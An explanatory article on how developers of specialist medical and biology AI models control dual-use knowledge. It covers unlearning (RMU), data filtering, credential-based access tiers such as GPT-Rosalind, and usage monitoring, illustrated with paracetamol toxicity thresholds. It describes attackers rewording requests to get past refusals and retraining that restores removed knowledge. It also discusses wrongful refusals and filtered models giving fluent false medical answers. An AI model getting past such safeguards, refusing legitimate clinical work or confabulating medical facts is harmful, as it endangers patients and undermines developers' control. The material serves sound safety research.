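# Removing, restricting or monitoring knowledge in specialist AI models when the same facts protect and harm

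## Knowledge that both treats and poisons, and three ways to control it

Developers train or adapt some AI models for a single sector, such as medicine, pharmacy, toxicology or protein design. Users of these specialist models include doctors, pharmacists, laboratory scientists and patients, many of whom need to know what harms the human body and at what point. Some of that knowledge is just as useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Researchers and developers disagree about how to handle it. Some would remove it from the model, some would offer it only to users who can prove who they are, and others would answer nearly everyone and monitor for misuse.

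Paracetamol (acetaminophen in North America) is a good test case because so many homes have it. A parent who has found a toddler next to an open bottle, a nurse looking after a teenager who has taken an overdose, and a person who intends to poison a relative might all ask a medical chatbot when paracetamol becomes dangerous. The true answer is the same for all three, and the chatbot can't tell them apart from the wording. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts that ask for the same information. OpenAI had trained its model o3 to refuse harmful requests, but o3 fully answered a prompt whose wording left the user's intent unclear.

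### Reading the nomogram

The nurse's version of the question has an unusually exact answer. In *Acetaminophen poisoning and toxicity* (1975), the physicians Barry Rumack and Henry Matthew published the Rumack–Matthew nomogram, a chart doctors still use. They built it from only 64 past cases, according to *Paracetamol as a toxic substance for children*. The horizontal axis shows the hours since the patient swallowed paracetamol, and the vertical axis shows its concentration in the blood on a logarithmic scale. A line slopes down across the chart. A doctor takes a blood sample, marks the result on the chart, and gives the antidote, acetylcysteine, if the point is on or above the line.

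Acetylcysteine restores the liver's stock of glutathione, which neutralises a toxic by-product of paracetamol before it can damage liver cells. *Trends in Fomepizole Use for Acetaminophen Poisoning in the United States; 2013–2024* reports that the antidote nearly always prevents severe liver damage and death if the patient gets enough of it early. Even so, paracetamol causes more of the poisoning deaths reported to US poison centres than any other substance. Patients whose livers are already damaged when treatment starts are at particular risk.

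The line falls by half every four hours. If it starts at L milligrams per litre at four hours, its value after t hours is L × (1/2)^((t − 4)/4). American doctors start at 150, so their line is at 75 at eight hours and 37.5 at twelve. British doctors start at 100, as *Evaluation of cut-off values in acute paracetamol poisoning for safe termination* notes, so their line is at 50 and 25 at the same times. A patient with 60 milligrams per litre at eight hours is above the British line and below the American one, so the patient would get the antidote in Leeds but not in Boston, if the doctor there went by the chart alone. Thompson, Fatima and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Amending the Acetylcysteine Marketing Authorisation on Treatment of Paracetamol Overdose*, describe a patient in York whose level was 96 at 4.3 hours, just above the British line of about 95. Staff misread the point as below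 the line, and the patient did not get the antidote.

The chart applies only to a single overdose, and a blood sample taken less than four hours afterward may miss the peak, according to MSD Manuals' *Rumack-Matthew nomogram for single acute acetaminophen ingestions*. Doctors therefore can't use it for patients who took the drug in stages or can't say when they took it. British doctors now give such patients the antidote whatever the blood test shows.

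Doctors use the line to decide when to treat, but it also marks where danger begins, because Rumack and Matthew placed it by comparing blood levels with liver damage. A French guideline, *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning*, combines the two meanings when it recommends the antidote for patients above "the line of liver toxicity". A student who learns when to treat therefore also learns roughly when the drug harms. Coinciding knowledge is a useful name for facts like this one, which serve both protection and harm, so that nobody can teach one use without the other.

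"Near enough" is needed because the American line runs 25% below the original. The US Food and Drug Administration insisted on the lower line for safety, and MSD Manuals explains the gap as an allowance for errors in the blood test and in the estimated time of the overdose. About 1% of patients below the American line still develop liver damage, according to *Pattern of Paracetamol Poisoning*. So the line marks a change in risk and is set cautiously low. It is also a fairly mild example of dangerous knowledge, since a poisoner without a laboratory can do little with a blood level.

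Where to put the line depends on which mistake seems worse. Until 2012 British doctors used a line starting at 200 for most patients, and kept the 100-line for people at higher risk, such as the malnourished. After a young girl died of an overdose, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency moved everyone to the 100-line, expecting to save about one more life every two years. The number of patients treated in hospital for paracetamol poisoning then rose by almost half, according to an estimate in the University of Edinburgh's *Paracetamol poisoning costing NHS millions*. At York, Thompson and colleagues found that the share of patients between the two lines who received the antidote rose from 51% to 98%, and the median hospital stay for all paracetamol overdoses from 15 hours to 24. Anyone who decides which questions a medical model will answer has to make a similar choice,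 but without fifty years of blood tests to guide them.

### Who handles this knowledge now

To diagnose and treat patients, clinicians need information about thresholds and mechanisms at the bedside, often within minutes. Their licence is the public's main assurance that they will use this information properly.

Poison centres advise the public or clinicians on suspected poisonings, and countries differ on who may call. In the United States, anyone can phone free at any hour and reach a nurse or pharmacist who works under a medical toxicologist, according to *A survey of poison control centers worldwide* (Pourmand, Wang and Mazer, 2012). In the United Kingdom, only registered health professionals may use the National Poisons Information Service and its database, TOXBASE. A worried parent there rings a general health line, where a nurse can look the product up. In both countries, members of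 the public get advice about one case from a trained person but cannot browse the database themselves. Neither arrangement keeps toxicology secret, however, because anyone can read peer-reviewed reports on chemicals for free on INCHEM, an internationally backed website that Pourmand and colleagues also describe.

Pharmacy regulators mostly control the product. They decide which medicines a shop may sell without a pharmacist, how many tablets go in a pack and what the label must disclose. Australia's regulator, for example, introduced smaller packs and new sales rules for paracetamol in February 2025, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*.

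### How closely the two uses overlap

AI researchers usually call this dual-use knowledge, which *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) defines as knowledge that is valuable for legitimate science and dangerous if misused. The term covers a large part of medicine and chemistry, but it does not distinguish between cases where the good and bad uses are closely linked and cases where they are easier to separate.

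Protective and harmful uses of knowledge are hardest to separate when both depend on the same fact. A toxicity threshold is the clearest example. Doctors use the level above which a drug does damage to decide whether a patient needs treatment, so developers cannot teach a model a safer number instead.

Sometimes the protective and harmful uses depend on the same mechanism. Nerve agents disable an enzyme that normally clears away acetylcholine, a chemical that nerves use to signal to muscles and glands. The signals do not switch off, and the victim can no longer breathe properly. Doctors give atropine, which blocks acetylcholine at some of the places where it acts, and an oxime, which can free the enzyme again. A model without this knowledge could still reproduce the antidote protocol, but it would give poor advice about a patient who failed to respond as expected, or a farm worker ill from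 an unfamiliar pesticide that acts in the same way. An attacker who learns the mechanism gains only a little, because they would still have to obtain a nerve agent.

Knowing how to make a nerve agent, or how to alter a germ so that it spreads more easily, is separable from knowing how to treat the victims. A doctor can treat every casualty of an attack without knowing how the attacker made the agent, so a hospital's model could lose that knowledge with little harm to patients. A protein-design model for vaccine or antitoxin research probably works much closer to the dangerous methods, which may be hard to separate from the laboratory's daily work. Even where the knowledge is separable in principle, removing it from a model may not last. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model which has lost a particular chemical synthesis may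 rebuild the ability from harmless knowledge that it still has.

### Where each control acts

Capability removal happens in training and covers any method that leaves a model unable to do something. With data filtering, developers leave chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. With unlearning, they change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Training a model to decline a request does not count, because the model still has the knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* makes the same distinction when it sorts safeguards by whether the developer modifies the outputs, the model's internal weights or the training data. Researchers who attempt removal pick a forget domain, the subject they want to erase, and a retain domain, the subjects they want to leave intact. They would have trouble with the paracetamol line, because the same number belongs in both domains.

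An access tier is a level of model ability open only to users who meet stated conditions, such as holding a professional licence. The British rule for TOXBASE, which predates chatbots, restricts access in the same way.

Usage monitoring takes place during and after use. Software or staff check questions, answers and account histories for signs of misuse. The company can then cut an answer short, suspend an account or alert someone.

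If the developer has removed the threshold from the model, the nurse, the parent and the poisoner in the opening example all get no answer. Under an access tier, the nurse gets the answer and the parent does not, while the poisoner gets it only if they are also a nurse. With monitoring alone, all three get the answer, and preventing a poisoning depends on someone spotting the poisoner in time to intervene.

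A developer can combine the controls, for instance by removing the procedures for making toxic agents, putting detailed toxicology behind a licence check and monitoring the rest. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot restrict access to the copies or see what users ask. Capability removal is the only one of the three controls that still applies to a downloaded copy, and further training can sometimes restore what the developer removed.

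### Two ways to get it wrong

Wrongful refusal means withholding an answer from someone who needed it for a legitimate purpose. Wrongful help means giving an answer to someone who uses it to do harm. Both definitions depend on who is asking and what they do next, so the same reply to the same question can be good advice for one person and wrongful help for another. This makes both errors hard to count from transcripts.

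*WildSEEK* (2026) sets out criteria for judging how well language models answer people who are looking for information. Its dual-use criterion, one attempt at a test for wrongful help, fails an answer if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it. Comparing before and after is sensible because it gives little weight to facts that everyone already has. But every answer is judged as if a harmful actor had asked the question. The criterion also fails answers that name drugs precisely enough to narrow a search, which a toxicologist can hardly avoid doing, yet it requires passing answers to fully support legitimate uses. A model can meet both requirements when the knowledge is a separable procedure, but often cannot when it is a threshold.

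The same difficulty limits an attractive compromise proposed in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which recommends that models give as much help as they safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and flat refusal. For example, a model might answer a biology question in general terms and leave out the details. This works when a general answer is useful, but a nurse who asks whether 60 at eight hours calls for treatment needs the specific detail.

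Not every refusal is wrongful. A model that tells a frightened parent to ring a poison centre immediately may be giving the best possible advice, as long as someone there answers. The same reply is less useful to a nurse who is already treating the patient, and when an antidote works best early, time spent looking elsewhere makes it less effective. Wrongful refusals are probably also harder for outsiders to notice than harmful answers, because a person who gets no answer usually just leaves, while a poisoning that involved a chatbot may end up in court.

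### Who might do harm

The label "bad actor" is too coarse for people who would use this knowledge to cause harm, because a control that stops one of them may have no effect on another.

Someone in crisis who may be thinking of self-harm is both the possible source of the harm and its victim. If they have already taken something before asking, a query that looks dangerous is a patient's request for help. A refusal that ends the conversation could be the worst available response.

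An impulsive person acts within minutes or hours, out of anger or despair, with whatever is at hand. They may harm themselves or someone else. They do little research or planning that a monitor could detect, but a short delay or an obstacle may be enough for the impulse to pass.

Insiders are nurses, pharmacists or laboratory workers who use their position to do harm. They hold the licence that an access tier requires, they often have lawful access to the substances, and their questions look like ordinary work. They also learned the thresholds in training, so removing those facts from a model would hardly slow them down.

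People who plan mass harm are rare and patient, and they will try several sources. A threshold for a household medicine is almost useless to them. They need to know how to make, enhance or spread an agent, which is the knowledge that treatment can most easily do without. So many more people could die that even a small chance of wrongly helping such a planner matters a great deal.

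## The case for removing the knowledge from the model

A patient attacker can word the same request to a chatbot in hundreds of ways, and if the developer has only trained the model to decline, the attacker needs just one that works. No wording will draw out an answer the model never learned. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for capability removal on this basis, because a model without hazardous knowledge is of little use to an attacker even after its other safeguards have failed.

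If the knowledge is removed, users also don't have to prove who they are or let anyone monitor their questions. With an access tier, the wrong person may get in using a borrowed or stolen licence. With usage monitoring, a person in crisis may not ask a question that a stranger might see. A developer who has removed the knowledge doesn't have to find out who is asking, guess what they intend or keep staff on call to respond to warnings.

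The case is strongest for open-weight models, because restricting and monitoring barely work there. As Baptista reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model announced in October 2026, without hacking-related data. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, and it still did better than its predecessor. The reduction is modest, but it applies to every copy people download.

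Another reason to leave some knowledge out of specialist models is that their jobs are narrow. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers need to train models on everything, according to an online thread by the AI researcher O'Brien (2026). Edwards suggested that a model for one public-sector task would be easier to contain. A model that checks prescriptions for drug interactions has no obvious need to know how to grow a virus, and the pharmacists who use it would probably never notice that this knowledge was missing.

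### Unlearning with RMU

Li and colleagues needed a way to measure hazardous knowledge before they could remove it. They built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Questions about actual weapons would have helped attackers, so experts wrote about neighbouring subjects, such as research that someone would have to understand first. A model that fails these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too. To check this, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. The model they tested scored similarly on the public and private questions, both before and after unlearning.

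The benchmark covers mainly offensive knowledge. Li and colleagues did not target defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because losing it would make a model less useful to people with good intentions. They wrote 408 chemistry questions to measure what models know, but did not try to remove that knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. Of the three WMDP subjects, chemistry is the closest to toxicology.

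Their unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes a model's activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) and passes to the next layer. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, picks one fairly early layer, and draws a random direction, u, which stays the same throughout. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

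Loss = F + α × R

F = mean of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget text

R = mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain text

Here h(t) is the list of activations in the model under training, and h₀(t) is the list in the frozen copy. The double bars and the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The forget term, F, shrinks as the activations on hazardous text approach c·u, a point in the random direction, and c sets how far out that point lies. The retain term, R, stays small as long as the activations on harmless text stay close to those in the frozen copy, and α sets how heavily R counts.

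Real models have thousands of activations per token, but this example uses two. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 5, so the target is (3, 4). A forget token at (1, 0) misses the target by 2 on one axis and 4 on the other, which adds 4 + 16 = 20 to the sum behind F. Training reduces this by pushing the token towards (3, 4). If the same adjustment moves a retain token from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2), the squared distance is only 0.01. However, Li and colleagues set α at 1,200 for one of their models, which turns 0.01 into a penalty of 12. Training therefore strongly favours changes that scramble the activations for hazardous text without disturbing anything else.

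The scrambling works because later layers have trouble processing activations that are much larger than usual, and the direction of those activations hardly matters. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, until Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from making them larger.

They tested RMU on several models that anyone could download. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25.

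| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| General knowledge | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |

The first two rows support removal, since accuracy on hazardous biology fell close to guessing and general knowledge barely changed. The virology row is much less encouraging, because its questions are ordinary textbook ones and both models lost the subject entirely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much. They had collected general biology papers as retain text but used Wikipedia articles instead, because RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. As a result, the retain term protected the model's general command of language but did little for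 subjects closely related to the hazard, which are the ones an infectious-disease doctor needs.

RMU also falls short for models whose weights are released, where the case for removal should be strongest. Li and colleagues found that further training can restore the removed knowledge, and they designed the method mainly for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

### Filtering whole documents

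Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data instead of removing the knowledge from a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents related to hazardous biology.

To find those documents, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then searched the training text for them. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into training. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the remaining documents and discard those it classified as hazardous. For example, the word search might flag a leaflet about covering coughs because it mentions pathogens, but the classifier should let it through.

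O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much rather than too little. In the main phase of training, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in the final phase, and only for one version of the model. In that phase the word search flagged 9.4% of documents and the classifier rejected 5.0%, so nearly half of the flagged documents were probably harmless. Filtering added little computation, since the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model.

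The filtered models did no better than guessing on one version of WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards. This resistance matters especially for open-weight models. EleutherAI's blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, argues that refusal training and input filters can work only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford statement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

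A filtered model can still use hazardous material that someone supplies with the question. In autumn 2026 O'Brien, the other lead researcher, wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, that it will work less well as models become more capable, and that the paper may have been too optimistic.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works for hazardous biology but much less well for toxic language. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, whereas it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. If they are right, the methods for enhancing a virus are a good target for filtering, because few documents describe them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left viral data out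 of training. The level at which a common medicine becomes toxic is a much worse target, because it appears in textbooks, treatment guidelines, package leaflets and case reports.

### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard each text whole. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests filtering individual tokens instead. One web page in its data describes a hydroponic farm and mentions *E. coli* in passing. A token filter can remove that mention and keep the rest of the page.

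Their experiment bears directly on specialist models because it used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the retain domain. They chose medicine as an ordinary subject to stand in for dangerous knowledge, not because they thought it was dangerous. They could train only small models, which would have shown too little dangerous ability to measure. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which let them see how much the damage spread.

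Rathi and Radford used the internal features of an existing model to label a sample of tokens as medical or not medical. They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of these tokens and ran it over the whole training text. The classifier read the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or to malicious software. It still disagreed with the labels for about 11% of tokens.

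The researchers handled the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank marker replaces each medical word, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may pick up some medicine from context. Removal leaves gaps in the text, but the model learns less medicine from it.

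For comparison, Rathi and Radford also trained models on unfiltered text and on text without medical documents. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing them also discarded a similar amount of non-medical text. The classifier also missed a lot of medical text, because most of the remaining documents contained at least a few medical words.

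The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford measured how much medicine a filtered model had lost by working out how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. They divided the filtered model's actual computing power by that figure and called the result the compute slowdown. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The token-removal model had therefore learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The slowdown also grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

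The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also asked the models the public's common health questions and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the replies. The token-filtered models' answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one chart in the paper shows a gap of up to twenty times.

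The wrong answers were often fluent. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, a rare and dangerous form of food poisoning, the unfiltered model correctly mentioned contaminated food. A model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another filtered model explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of air temperature. A model that has lost knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it, so removing dangerous facts can, on its own, lead to false answers that are also dangerous.

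Teaching the model to decline can fix this. Some researchers had expected filtering to make that harder, because they thought a model has to understand a subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

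This is probably because a model can easily tell words that appeared in its training data from words that didn't, and to a token-filtered model, medicine is the unfamiliar part of the language. This also limits refusal training, because the model has trouble telling one unfamiliar topic from another. The token-filtered models were noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to send every health question to a doctor or a poison centre, but not to refuse questions about poisons while answering questions about antidotes.

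### A medical model without medicine

These results are a good argument for removal if the developer is building a general chatbot. Token filtering removed a large subject with little effect on the most closely related one, and the resulting model could learn to refer people elsewhere. The developer of a medical model would have reason to object, because Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology and disease as medicine, which covers most of what a hospital's AI model needs to know. Their definition includes the paracetamol treatment line and the antidote. The filtered model's near-chance score on the licensing exam showed that the filter had worked, but it would also give a hospital good reason not to buy the model.

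A developer could try to remove something narrower, such as toxicology or a handful of poisons, but there is less evidence that this works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit unsafe abilities that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones. Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument because their classifier labels words by topic, not by what a reader might do with them. They consider filtering hard to get right for dual-use information, but still think it safer than relying on safeguards that developers add after training.

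Timing is another problem for specialist models. Many developers of medical models take a general model from another company and train it further on medical text. They can't filter data that the other company has already used. If that company had filtered out medicine, the medical training would put much of it back, as intended. Filtering is also less effective when it starts late. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models that went through the first 40% of training before filtering began lost about ten times less of the subject, by the compute measure, than models with filtering from the start. A company that wants a medical model without certain knowledge would probably have to control the training data from the start, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with training data can be expensive, slow and prone to error.

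None of this rules out removing separable knowledge, such as the methods for making a nerve agent or enhancing a virus. But the nurse interpreting a paracetamol result needs knowledge of the subject that Rathi and Radford removed.

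## The case for giving the knowledge only to verified users

A hospital needs a model that knows the paracetamol treatment line, but the developer can choose who else may use it. Supporters of access tiers want to restrict who uses the model and leave its training data unchanged, because a fact like the treatment line is dangerous only when certain people have it.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the case with the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher has to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. As with the paracetamol question, the wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

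Wybitul calls such requests the grey zone. Their harm depends on who is asking and why, whereas other requests can be judged by their content alone. Developers' work to make models harder to trick does little good here, because a patient attacker may need only ordinary questions, such as ones about antibodies, which models answer without being tricked.

Many models are already trained to give fuller answers when the user seems to have a legitimate reason for asking. But they judge this from what the user has typed, and anyone can claim to be a nurse. Wybitul finds the same weakness in the separate filters that developers run alongside their models. The proposed remedy is to use evidence from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, such as an identity check, a position at a known institution or a government certificate.

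### Matching subjects to credentials

In Wybitul's framework, the model refuses everyone's grey-zone requests by default, and users unlock particular subjects by proving something about themselves. A developer and experts in the field would divide it into categories by risk and decide what proof each category requires.

In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low-risk and open to anyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, are moderate-risk and require an identity check. Information about viral surface proteins is high-risk and requires a biosafety certificate.

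Official risk lists are a starting point, but they mostly grade whole organisms or compounds. Work with a single dangerous germ draws on many pieces of knowledge, from buying supplies to running specialised equipment, and experts would have to rate each piece by how often people use it to help or to harm. Wybitul is encouraged by the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. This is a fair precedent for chemicals, but knowledge that can both protect and harm is probably harder to list, and Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist of parts that harmless work also requires.

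For the moderate category, developers could use commercial identity services or ORCID, a register that gives researchers a permanent identifier, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. An identity check leaves a record for investigators and may deter people who don't want to leave one. It doesn't show that someone is trustworthy, and anyone can register with ORCID. For the high-risk category, Wybitul suggests certificates that show the holder can handle sensitive material responsibly.

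A classifier then has to check, as the model produces an answer, whether the answer belongs to a restricted category and whether the user's account has the right credential. If the answer is very likely restricted and the credential is missing, the system refuses and explains which verification would unlock the answer. If the classification is uncertain, the system might let the model finish, keep a more detailed log and run a further safety review before the user sees anything. Users whose requests repeatedly lead to restricted subjects could face tighter limits.

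The developer of a toxicology model could let everyone see the advice to ring a poison centre, but might require a nursing or medical registration to see the blood paracetamol levels at which an overdose should be treated. A nurse would prove their registration once and could then get a direct answer in the middle of the night, while a parent would get only the poison centre's number.

### What verification would cost

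Wybitul separates two uses of the framework, and the argument is much stronger for the one where a developer asks for verification only when the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing, because they can accept the refusal they would have received anyway or prove who they are and get an answer. Safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to keep out nearly all attackers, although that is a demanding condition.

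The other use is to require verification for answers now open to everyone. This could stop a model from helping some people it shouldn't, but every legitimate user would have to be verified, and some would fail or give up. To show that the burden can be small, Wybitul imagines a badly designed system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. Using Anthropic's data on how people use its models, Wybitul estimates that this would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one of Anthropic's existing filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

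That estimate comes from a general chatbot, where most questions fall outside the restricted categories. On a toxicology model, nearly every question could fall into one, so we can't infer much about specialist models from the estimate. Specialist models have a different advantage because most of their users belong to a known profession and can verify once, when they open an account. A hospital, for example, has already checked its nurses' registrations by the time it gives them a login.

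Wybitul's paper is a proposal and includes no experiment on whether verification reduces misuse. Wybitul acknowledges that tying real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that researchers in some countries can't obtain the certificates a developer might demand. Wybitul suggests approving them manually in the meantime.

### Licences, clinicians' tools and the FDA

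Medicine has long used credentials to decide who can see certain information. A doctor who looks up a drug in TOXBASE, for example, doesn't have to justify each search, because professional registration serves as the justification.

Prescribing works in a similar way. An American doctor needs a state licence to prescribe at all, and a separate registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration to prescribe controlled drugs such as morphine. This is close to Wybitul's scheme of stricter proof for riskier categories. A licence also offers more assurance than an identity check, because the holder has trained for years, a professional body can investigate complaints, and a doctor who abuses the right to prescribe can lose their career. However, a pharmacist can still question a prescription before handing over the drug, whereas a user has the information as soon as the model answers.

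Some AI tools for clinicians already check credentials. OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published research, asks US clinicians to verify themselves with their National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies them in billing and health records. Those numbers are listed in a public online directory, so checking the number alone would not prove that the user is the clinician it belongs to.

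American law gives developers another reason to aim their products at professionals. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to health professionals and let them independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It also can't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or their carers doesn't qualify. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same distinction in its guidance on decision-support software, which it revised in January 2026.

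A paracetamol calculator for nurses could be exempt from US device regulation if it showed its working, while one that told parents whether to go to hospital could not use that exemption. Congress drew this distinction because a trained nurse is better placed than a frightened parent to spot a bad recommendation, not to restrict access to knowledge. The exemption depends on whom the developer intends the software for and doesn't require anyone to check a licence, so a company could qualify without preventing a poisoner from using the software.

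### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology and drug discovery, is the clearest example of a specialist model that relies on an access tier. When OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026, it limited access to qualified business customers in the United States, and early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

A new version followed in June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company further trained GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, on life sciences material. Unlike with GPT-5.5, OpenAI trained the new model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, though it still trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For the large area in between, the primary safeguard is what the company calls trusted access. OpenAI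 put the model's biological and chemical abilities in its "High" risk category, below "Critical".

OpenAI also runs GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without the automated monitor that blocks potentially unsafe answers in real time on its more widely available flagship models. Instead, it looks for misuse afterwards, using automated classifiers, patterns in an account or organisation, information from the customer and sometimes a specialist's review. It can then ask the customer questions, narrow the access or withdraw it. How closely OpenAI can look depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI receives.

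This concession matters to scientists because a filter that interrupts an experiment on a virus whenever the text mentions a virus would make the model useless to them. But if the model fails to recognise a malicious request, the user gets the answer, and withdrawing the account later doesn't take it back. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on giving access to the right people.

OpenAI vets organisations more than individuals when deciding who gets access. In *Request access*, the application form from the preview period, it asks organisations for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person responsible for safety. The person who submits the form must pass a government ID check. OpenAI also reviews the intended use, verifies that the business is genuine and runs compliance checks.

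After approval, the customer does much of the work. It must give access only to staff who need the model, train them, guard against misuse by insiders and remove anyone who no longer needs it. OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, also forbids customers from offering the model to outsiders through their own products. A university email address isn't enough to get access, because approval for one laboratory doesn't cover the rest of the university.

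The arrangement makes sense in a drug company, which already knows its chemists, controls its buildings and has a good deal to lose from misuse. It would be harder to use in a small pharmacy, where the person responsible for safety might also be the only user. Approving an employer also does not reveal what each employee intends, which is the obvious weakness of trusting institutions.

OpenAI has steadily widened access to GPT-Rosalind. In May, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biological defence. The June version was open to eligible organisations worldwide as a research preview. That preview ended on 11 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, but the model is still limited to organisations that pass the review. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing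 GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access for academic laboratories, but only at US universities.

When OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* on 30 October 2026, it was offering two tiers of access, each requiring separate approval. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and uses the 5.5 model. The Research tier is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and also includes GPT-6 Rosalind, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Discovery is monitored more strictly than Research, so organisations that have passed the harder review get the stronger model with less strict monitoring. Substituting vetting for monitoring in this way is reasonable if the vetting is good, but it makes mistakes in the vetting more serious.

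GPT-Rosalind is simpler than Wybitul's framework because OpenAI offers separate models to separate groups instead of matching every answer to a credential. Wybitul considers this approach robust but impractical, because a developer might need dozens of versions. OpenAI has avoided that problem by sorting customers into only two tiers and offering a handful of models.

A larger difficulty is that restricting GPT-Rosalind to verified users may add little protection. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory work, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. In medicinal chemistry the scores were 27.5% and 25.1%, and in genomics 21.6% and 20.4%. These tests measure useful research, not the ability to do harm, but they suggest that GPT-5.5, which is widely available, already had most of the skill. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better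 than GPT-Rosalind, which had received no special training in virology.

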